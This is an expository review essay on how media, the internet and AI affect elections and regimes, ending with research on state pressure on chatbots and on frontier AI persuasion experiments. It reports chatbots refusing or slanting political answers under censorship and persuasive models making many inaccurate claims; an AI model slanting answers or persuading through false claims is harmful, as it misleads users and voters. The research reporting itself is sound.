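Over a whole campaign, joining Twitter raised donations by 0.7% to 2% more in high-use states than in low-use ones. The difference was 1% to 3.1% for politicians who had never won a seat in Congress and negligible for those who had. The lower figures apply if the benefit ended after eight weeks, and the higher ones if it continued until election day.

Twitter seems to have helped newcomers by making them known. The extra donations came from people who had not given to the candidate before, and politicians who already had a Facebook account gained nothing. The effect was larger for House candidates than for Senate candidates, who tend to be better known. Party advertising in Mexico followed the same pattern.

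The sums were too small to change many elections. On the most generous assumption, the average candidate in 2014 gained $7,728. At the $200 a vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television advertising, that would buy about 39 votes. The full benefit of joining could be larger, because the method measures only the difference between high-use and low-use states. But it would have to be many times larger to matter outside a very close race.

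### A few politicians get most of the attention

By the end of the 2010s almost every member of Congress was on Twitter, so having an account no longer made anyone stand out. *The Returns to Viral Media* (Böken, Draca and colleagues, 2025) matched more than a million tweets by 501 members with the donations they received each day between January 2019 and October 2020. Members averaged almost 3,000 likes a day, but the median was 31. The 25 most popular members received 77% of all likes.

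Members raised measurably more money only on days when they received a very large number of likes. Böken and colleagues counted a member as going viral on any day that ranked in the top 10% for likes, which required about 1,700 likes. On those days, members who received any small donations got 5.3% more than usual. Days in the bottom 80% had no measurable effect. The five most popular members went viral on an average of 605 of the 670 days, compared with 31 days for members outside the top 50. Going viral that often raised the top five's donations over the election cycle by an estimated 10% to 25%.

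A member might go viral because of an event that would have brought in donations anyway, so Böken and his co-authors checked where the money came from. They found that in months when a member was popular on Twitter, the member received donations from more of the counties where many people used the site. Some of those counties had taken up Twitter early because local people joined during the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where the company promoted itself. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used only the differences in Twitter use that went back to the festival.

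Attention to members was about as unequal on Twitter as in the older national media. The top 25 members on cable news received 78% of its mentions of members, and the top 25 in the *New York Times* received 75%. But only 56% of the 50 most popular members on Twitter were also among the top 50 on cable news. Young or ideologically extreme members were more likely to go viral, but long-serving members were not. Social media may therefore change some of the members who get the most attention without spreading attention more evenly.

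Voters' attention is also limited, so candidates compete for it even though anyone can open an account for free. When one member went viral, others who shared many of the same followers became less likely to go viral that day.

Böken and his co-authors contrast their results with those of Petrova and colleagues, and argue that newcomers benefited while Twitter was new, but that later only politicians who regularly went viral did. This is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it, because everyone they studied already held office and because they measured the effect of going viral, whereas Petrova and colleagues measured the effect of opening an account. Even if only a few politicians benefit from a medium, it can still suit challengers, who often have more reason to take risks.

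### Votes for governing parties

The internet can also change how people vote, even if they follow no politicians online, by changing what they learn about their government. Studies of this wider effect compare places that got internet access at different times, regardless of how candidates used it.

In Malaysia, the Barisan Nasional coalition had governed since independence in 1957. In *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion*, Miner (2015) estimated how much the internet contributed to the coalition's losses in the 2008 election. He used each area's distance from the main network cables to predict how many people would be online. He attributes 6.6 percentage points of the swing against the coalition to the internet, nearly half the total. This estimate would be too high if areas near the cables were turning against the government for other reasons.

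Malaysia's ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament in a swing that might have ended a government elsewhere, but it stayed in power for another ten years. An openDemocracy article from that period cited Malaysia as evidence that the internet can help people protest while posing no real threat to an authoritarian system. That argument was too pessimistic, since voters removed the coalition in 2018.

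The broadest evidence comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing freely and sharing video. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from 51%.

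Several checks support the conclusion that 3G caused the fall in confidence. Confidence did not start to drop before the networks arrived. Frequent lightning slows the spread of networks by making them more expensive to run, and using lightning to predict coverage gave similar results. 3G also did not make people gloomier in general, since it did not affect their satisfaction with life or their confidence in the local police, whose work they could judge for themselves.

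People seem to have been responding partly to real information. Corruption scandals raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. Guriev and colleagues found that the internet hurt most governments, but in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government, perhaps because people could see how much worse things were elsewhere.

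"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In the average region, the share of people with 3G access rose from 37% to 90%, which cut the governing party's vote by 4.7 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Part of the change came from a 2-point fall in turnout, but some voters also switched parties.

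Dividing the 4.7 points by the 53-point rise in access gives an effect of about 9 points among the people who gained it. This is much larger than the effect of campaign contact, which Kalla and Broockman's best guess puts at one voter persuaded in 800. The two figures are compatible because a leaflet is one message in the last weeks of a campaign, whereas 3G changed what people read and watched every day for years. Together they suggest that a new medium can have large effects on elections even when the campaigns that use it persuade hardly anyone.

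The pattern also appears outside Europe. Yeandle (2025), in *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies*, studied an election in Malawi whose result was later overturned. Both the ruling party's vote share and the number of election irregularities fell in areas that had newly gained 3G. Some of the votes the party lost may therefore have been ones it would otherwise have gained unfairly.

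In the United States, Twitter's users leaned towards the Democrats, and this seems to have mattered more than who held office. Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who developed the method based on the Texas festival, found that Twitter lowered the Republican vote in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections but had little effect on races for Congress. Donald Trump was the Republican candidate both times, first as a challenger for an open presidency and then as the incumbent. Miner (2012), in *Essays on the role of the internet in development and political change*, reports from work with Valentino Larcinese that the earlier spread of the internet also moved votes and small donations towards the Democrats.

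### Getting past the gatekeepers

Guriev and colleagues could not explain why populists gained from 3G when other opposition parties did not. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) suggests that populists benefit from a medium without barriers to entry, and that their simpler messages suit short posts. Green parties ask voters to accept responsibility for the planet, which may be a harder case to make over mobile internet.

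Jungherr, Schroeder and Stier (2019) give a fuller explanation in *Digital Media and the Surge of Political Outsiders*. They argue that outsiders, meaning politicians and groups from beyond the established party system, used to need help from institutions they opposed. Parties had the volunteers, donors and organisers, and journalists decided whose views reached a mass audience. Outsiders had to moderate their demands to win this support, and those who refused usually faded from view. Digital media let outsiders recruit supporters and reach an audience without the help of parties or journalists.

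Outsiders have done this in different ways. Barack Obama in 2008 and Bernie Sanders in 2016 ran for the Democratic nomination against Hillary Clinton, who had much of the party's establishment behind her. They built their own email lists of donors, volunteers and voters. Donald Trump, one of 17 major candidates for the Republican nomination in 2016, relied less on organisation. His offensive tweets attracted news coverage that the other candidates could not match. Editors might once have ignored the tweets, but online competition had made news organisations more dependent on whatever drew an audience.

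Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party founded in 2013 to oppose the government's policy on the euro, combined both approaches. It used Facebook to build a community of supporters and direct them to friendly news sources, and it provoked journalists into covering its most extreme statements. A leaked strategy paper described provocation as a central part of its 2017 campaign. The party won 12.6% of the vote that year and entered the national parliament.

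The argument explains how outsiders can succeed, but not how often they do, because Jungherr and his co-authors chose prominent cases and thousands of obscure candidates had the same tools. Trump was already a television celebrity, and the AfD grew during a bitter national argument about immigration. Without digital media, either might still have found a large audience, as Coughlin did on the radio. Jungherr and his co-authors describe digital media as a contributing cause that does not determine who succeeds.

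Getting past gatekeepers does not always threaten those in power. In China, ultranationalists use online forums to attack officials they consider too liberal or too friendly to the West. This helps some factions within the Communist Party against others, and the government tolerates much of this criticism because it tends to support the regime.

### Does the advantage last?

Outsiders can lose their advantage when established parties copy them. In Australia in 2001, only 5% of Coalition candidates and 15% of Labor candidates considered the internet very or extremely important for campaigning. By 2010, more than half of each group did. In Portugal in 2022, the older parties posted more often than the new ones. PAN, an animal-rights and environmental party, had succeeded early on Facebook, but by 2022 its average number of likes per post was among the lowest.

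Challengers can also fail to turn attention into a lasting organisation. Germany's Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and open government, won seats in several state parliaments between 2009 and 2013. Its members used an online platform to debate policy and make decisions together. The party faded as quickly as it had risen, after established parties adopted positions on internet policy, its main issue, and its open structure left factions fighting in public over who could speak for it.

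The AfD has lasted much longer, so decline is not inevitable. After its early successes it shifted its focus from the euro to immigration, an issue on which other parties were less willing to copy it. It also had a conventional party structure, and seats in parliament gave it money and staff that did not depend on Facebook.

An outsider who wins office then has a record to defend. Obama made peace with his party after winning the nomination, and Jungherr and his co-authors argue that this cost him some of the voters who wanted a challenge to the establishment. Trump continued to attack the media and much of Washington as president. He had one of the largest audiences on Twitter and still lost in 2020, though one election during a pandemic is weak evidence about the value of an online following.

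The European elections provide a better test. Guriev and colleagues found that governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, even when they were populist. Populists governed in only some of the countries, so this result rests on fewer elections than the main one. The result suggests that populists gained from 3G partly because most were in opposition, and that it would probably hurt them once they governed.

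A party loses its lead in using a new tool once rivals adopt it, but a governing party cannot escape criticism by using social media better. This may be why the effect of 3G on confidence in government stayed roughly constant between 2008 and 2017, while individual parties gained and lost their lead online. Governments can, however, censor the internet, and where they did, 3G did not reduce their approval.

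## What happens when those in power control the channel?

Guriev and colleagues found that 3G did not hurt governments that censor the internet, but those governments differ from others in many ways, so the finding cannot show how much control of a medium matters. German radio offers a better test, because control of it changed hands within weeks in 1933 while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same.

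### German radio under three controllers

In the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1918 and 1933, the state supervised radio and at first kept most politics off it. Around 1929 the government introduced political news slanted in its favour. The Nazis, then a challenger party, had very little access to radio. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government filled the radio with Nazi propaganda before the election of 5 March. By the summer Germany was a dictatorship, with all other parties banned and radio under Nazi control.

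*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals in each of these periods. As with Coughlin's broadcasts, reception depended partly on distance and terrain.

| Period | Who controlled radio | What happened where reception was better |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1932 | Weimar governments | The Nazi vote grew more slowly |
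| February and March 1933 | Hitler's new government | Radio now helped the Nazis |
| After March 1933 | The Nazi dictatorship | More people joined the party, and more denounced Jews to the authorities |

An earlier draft of the study reports that about a month of Nazi broadcasting undid all of radio's earlier effect. The reversal was most likely this fast because listeners had no alternative. American newspaper readers could choose a paper they agreed with, but German radio owners heard whatever the state's stations broadcast, so whoever ran those stations could reach people who would never have bought a Nazi newspaper.

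The election of March 1933 was not free. Stormtroopers attacked the Nazis' opponents, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Because this intimidation happened all over Germany, comparing places with better and worse radio reception removes much of its effect. The comparison would still exaggerate radio's influence if the intimidation was worse where the signal was strong.

The Weimar governments controlled the radio but still lost power to the Nazis. The Nazis' national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, even though radio slowed their growth for most of that time. In March 1933, when they had the radio, the police and the stormtroopers, they won 43.9%, still short of a majority. The Depression and the collapse of the centre and right parties mattered far more than who controlled the radio.

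Hitler's speeches also seem to have won few votes when his opponents could answer them. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert examined his public appearances before five national elections and found a negligible effect on the Nazi vote in all but one. The exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. In early 1933, radio made the campaign one-sided across the whole country.

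Under the Nazi dictatorship, the effect of anti-Semitic radio propaganda depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found it was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they measured partly by attacks on Jews in the fourteenth century. In places where anti-Semitism had been weak, the broadcasts reduced hostile acts against Jews.

In the first group of places, propaganda may have worked by telling people who already hated their Jewish neighbours that the state approved and that others felt the same way. These listeners could then denounce their neighbours with less risk of disapproval. Elsewhere, the same broadcasts may have shown listeners how extreme the regime was. A dictator who controls every station can therefore still lose support by broadcasting. An average effect would hide this, and the standard persuasion rate is calculated on the assumption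 that it never happens.

The growth in party membership is harder to interpret. Radio may have converted people, or it may have convinced them that the regime would last and that joining would be good for their careers. Either would have helped the Nazis, but only the first is persuasion in the usual sense.

### Russia's independent channel

In Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, the two main state-controlled television channels backed Unity, a party that the Kremlin had created only months earlier and that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, supported. NTV, a private channel owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it.

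*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares areas with and without NTV. Which areas had the signal was largely accidental once measured local differences were taken into account. NTV's presence cut the vote for Unity, the government's party, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of Unity's lost supporters probably stayed at home.

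If the effect was the same wherever people could receive NTV, the channel reduced Unity's national vote share by almost 7 percentage points, in an election where Unity won about 23%. That is much larger than most media effects on votes. One reason may be that Unity was so new. Few voters could have had firm opinions about it, and the same was true of the parties that gained most from advertising in Mexico. In Russia, the little-known party was on the government's side, so an independent channel could do it unusual damage.

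The government soon moved against NTV. Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000 and held him for several days. In April 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over the channel, and many of its journalists left. Some moved to another private channel, TV6, which went off the air in January 2002. Its successor, TVS, lasted until June 2003. After that, Russians had no national television channel independent of the government.

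Peru provides a rare measure of how much such control is worth to a government. In the 1990s its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept records of what he paid. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that Montesinos paid a channel owner about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bought, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Within days President Alberto Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand.

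Montesinos controlled nearly all of Peruvian television, but he lost power because one small channel broke a damaging story and other broadcasters repeated it. A government has to control every outlet if it relies on hiding a particular fact, but it can tolerate a few small critics if it only wants most people to hear its version of events.

### Blocking websites

Anybody can publish on the internet, so a government cannot control it by taking over a few stations. China's government therefore blocks many foreign websites, including most Western news sites. Citizens can get round the blocks with software that hides which sites they visit, but this takes some effort and often costs money.

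Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether that effort and cost were what kept people from uncensored news. They gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software for bypassing the blocks. For the first few months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit foreign news sites. A control group kept its usual censored internet.

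Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Those who were also encouraged to read it did so, and continued after the encouragement stopped. So they had not read such news earlier because they did not know what it could offer them, rather than because they were indifferent to it. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the experiment, these students also became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China.

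The students told others some of what they had learned, but not enough to spread it widely. Chen and Yang calculated from these results that the censorship system could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. The calculation probably applies best to ordinary times, since news may spread much faster in a crisis. The students were also among the best-educated people in the country, so other citizens might have shown more or less interest.

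Blocking seems to work best when people don't notice what they are missing. During protests in Hong Kong in 2014, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland were using for ordinary photographs. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many of them got software to get around the block. The software also gave them access to other blocked sites, and some went on to join Twitter and read forbidden pages on Wikipedia.

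### Changing the subject

Censors can also bury a discussion under other posts instead of deleting it. Observers had long believed that the Chinese government secretly paid people to argue for it online, at a rumoured rate of 50 cents a post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked this using leaked emails from a local propaganda office, which contained more than 43,000 such posts.

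Almost none of the Chinese government's fabricated social media posts argued with critics or discussed controversial subjects. Most praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and they appeared in bursts, often when there was a risk of protest. Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public* reports the researchers' estimate of up to 448 million fabricated comments a year nationwide.

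This number is much less certain than the description of the posts, because it assumes that the rest of China resembles one district. King and his co-authors also studied what the government wrote, not what readers did afterwards. The strategy still makes sense. Answering a complaint draws attention to it, and persuading a critic is difficult, while a flood of cheerful posts only has to make the complaint harder to find. A regime can benefit from easy communication in this way without changing anybody's mind.

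### Surveillance and later protest

Surveillance can also help a regime without changing anyone's opinion, by stopping discontented people from acting together. This matters most where voters cannot remove the government.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial-recognition AI, which Chinese police use to identify people in crowds and follow suspects. They matched police purchases of the technology with reports of protests, public demands and threats in each prefecture, an administrative area usually made up of a city and its surroundings. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

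When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police bought AI where there was trouble, so places with a lot of AI might have had more protests even if the technology was suppressing them. Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to get round this problem. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have a protest too. The researchers could then test whether weather that favoured protest had less effect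 where police already owned more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because somebody still had to watch the footage. AI that other government departments had bought made no difference either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run cities.

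The main weakness is that the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A police force that invested in AI might also have recruited more informers or trained its officers better. Accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result, but the data would not show other improvements. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The study is good evidence that police AI suppresses some protest, but the size of the effect could be quite different from a quarter.

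The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of winning its first police contract after local unrest, an AI firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. The firm was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Much of the new software was for commercial customers, so a regime that buys AI to control its citizens may help its firms compete abroad. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

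### Helping people to protest

Networks that help a state watch its citizens can also help those citizens organise. The strongest evidence comes from Russia, where claims of fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election set off large demonstrations. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the influence of VK, the country's leading social network. Pavel Durov founded VK while he was a student in St Petersburg, and his fellow students spread it to their home cities. The researchers used the chance variation in where those students came from to separate VK's effect from other differences between cities.

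A 10% increase in the share of a city's population using VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Support for the government was higher where more people used VK, so the network seems to have increased protest by helping existing opponents find each other and agree on a time and place, rather than by turning people against the government. Whether VK appears to have favoured the regime or its challengers therefore depends on whether we measure public opinion or protest turnout.

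Mobile phones had a similar effect in Africa. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that phones made protests more common during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about. In both Africa and Russia, the technology made it easier for people to act on grievances they already had.

China's censors appear to distinguish between criticism and coordination. In an earlier study, King, Pan and Roberts found that the censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts about events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government. Criticism can show the central government which local officials are unpopular, but a crowd may turn against the government.

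Protest organisers do not always keep their gains. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet on 28 January 2011, during demonstrations that activists had partly organised on Facebook. The crowds kept growing, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. But the army took over, and in 2013 it removed the elected president who followed. Online coordination had helped Mubarak's opponents bring him down, but it had not given them an organisation that could hold power.

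In Russia the state eventually gained influence over the network. Durov left VK in 2014, after saying he had refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters, and businessmen close to the Kremlin took full control. That takeover came more than two years after the Russian protests, whereas a state-controlled company took over NTV about sixteen months after the 1999 election.

### Control or technology?

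Who controls a medium explains the direction of its effect better than the type of medium does. Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed in a month, and television both promoted Unity and damaged it in the same election. In both cases, the message varied with who controlled the medium, while the audience used the same device. These results would not be expected if radio or television inherently favoured challengers or incumbents.

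But technology affects how easily anyone can take control. Hitler's government inherited a radio network that the state already supervised, and Putin's had to deal with one main private television channel. A sixteenth-century ruler who wanted to silence Protestant printers faced many small firms, some of them in other rulers' territories. The internet lies in between. Anybody can publish on it, but most traffic passes through a few network operators and platforms, which a determined government can pressure. A medium with few points of control will tend to favour incumbents once they hold those points, but until then it can work for either side. It is therefore misleading to ask whether the technology or who controls it matters more in general.

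Several cases do not fit this account. The East German regime gained from West German television, which its enemies ran and most of its citizens could watch. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive the broadcasts were more satisfied with the regime than those who could not. Many people watched for entertainment, which may have made life under the dictatorship more bearable.

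The regime fell in 1989 even though it had run its own press and broadcasting for forty years. Pinochet's government controlled Chilean television for most of his rule, then allowed the opposition a short nightly programme before the 1988 plebiscite. It lost, as the Weimar governments had. Control of the channel may decide who gains a slight advantage from it, but an economic collapse or the loss of a powerful ally can easily outweigh that advantage.

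### Governments and chatbots

A chatbot is easier to control than a social network in one respect, because a single company decides how it answers every user. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to ensure that the answers uphold "core socialist values" and do not encourage people to overthrow the state. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. The models must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions, so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse everything political.

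In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while the American models refused only a few per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Some of this could come from training on a censored internet rather than from deliberate instructions, but the gap between the two countries' models was probably too large for that to explain all of it.

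The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The agency has an interest in making a foreign rival look bad, but its finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

A government can also influence chatbots it does not regulate by changing the text they learn from. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that Chinese state media appeared often in the data used to train language models, and that further training on such material made a model more favourable to China's political institutions. Commercial chatbots also described China's government more favourably when users asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A state that has silenced its domestic critics may therefore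 gain an advantage in foreign models without planning to.

Deliberate attempts to influence chatbots have had less certain results. A Russian network of websites called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year, apparently more for machines than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found a rate of 5%. The chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered. The two tests used different questions, and the second gives a better idea of what most users would see.

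Elected governments have also begun to put pressure on chatbots. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. That month President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The American order applies only to what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

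## How persuasive is frontier AI, and where does its advantage come from?

Shaping a chatbot's answers brings political influence only if those answers change what people think. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) can change people's minds, and in text conversations it is more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the effects fade over the following months, and nearly all the evidence comes from paid study participants.

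### AI against skilled persuaders

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then chatted by text with a randomly assigned person or AI model that tried to persuade them, without knowing which it was. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of participants who faced a persuader and those of the control group.

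The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. Hackenburg and his co-authors held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

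| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

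The setting suited AI in some ways. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they could not use their voice or appearance. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text, and they were talking to strangers, whereas a message from a friend can carry more weight. The results apply most directly to campaign text messages and online chats, and less to doorstep conversations.

### More claims in less time

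AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out whether these differences explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching. They had practised against the AI that beat them, seen how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching did not clearly make them more persuasive. Their estimated improvement was 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. Unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI tied with them.

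AI's lead over the best human persuaders therefore comes from length and speed. Even without those advantages, AI matched elite debaters who had trained to beat it, which very few people could do.

Hackenburg and his co-authors argue that longer, faster replies work because they contain more factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, as they were hardly any more likely to feel deceived by persuaders who made a larger share of them.

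The evidence for length and speed is stronger than the evidence for the number of claims, because the experimenters restricted length and speed at random but never varied the number of claims on its own. Short, slow messages also give people more time to think of objections. The number of claims does not seem to be the whole explanation, since after coaching the debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the restricted AI, yet were just as persuasive.

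*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also complicates the argument. It compared a plain instruction to persuade with an instruction to rely on information. The information instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it made OpenAI's GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5 raised agreement with its position by 20 percentage points under the plain instruction and by 11 when told to rely on information. Opinions changed more in conversations that suggested a practical action, such as calling a representative, but not in those with more named sources and statistics. However, a chatbot may suggest actions mainly to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

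### Training and prompting

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The table shows how much different changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain (points) |
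|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text. This difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to. A company could therefore make its model much more persuasive without building a larger one, and perhaps without intending to.

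Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to pick the draft reply it predicted would change the other person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many models of this kind can run on a laptop, so a small group could use one without a large budget or a company's permission. Obtaining tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how opinions changed would be harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in both studies, does not release most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because somebody could use them to train persuasive models.

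In these experiments, telling the model about a participant's views and background so it could tailor its arguments never added more than a point. This matters for campaigns because a detailed voter database is expensive. A database may still help a campaign decide whom to contact, but a rival without one could argue almost as effectively with anyone it reached.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the models' claims to be accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. They estimate that a model combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.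 Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

The study also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study was much larger and could detect smaller differences, so it is better evidence that conversation helps. The size of the benefit probably depends on the model and the task.

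### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than support for a candidate. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how chatbots affected support for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

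The effects were much larger in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that effects also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. It also reports that chatbots did better when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality.

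One plausible explanation is that most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, whereas voters deciding on a psychedelics ballot measure had no familiar candidate or party label to go by. Party advertisements in Mexico and campaign contact in the United States also worked better where voters had less to rely on. But the experiments differed in country and campaign stage, so other explanations are possible.

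A single election cannot establish that AI persuasion favours incumbents, although the American result is consistent with that, since Harris was vice-president and her party held the White House. Chen and colleagues also found that models were better at moving people towards Democratic positions on immigration and the minimum wage than towards Republican ones. The models may argue better for one side, or the participants who started on the right may have been easier to move. Either could produce the same result whichever party was in office.

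Chen and Kalla have also tested AI against real campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. Newer models did better in the 2026 study. On immigration, a conversation with AI raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the 5.9 comes from the earlier study and is adjusted for differences between the participants.

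AI's advantage here is over a 30- to 60-second video. In the typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, which the participant had to read and answer. AI therefore has a larger effect on each person who agrees to talk, but it may not have a larger effect per minute of their attention.

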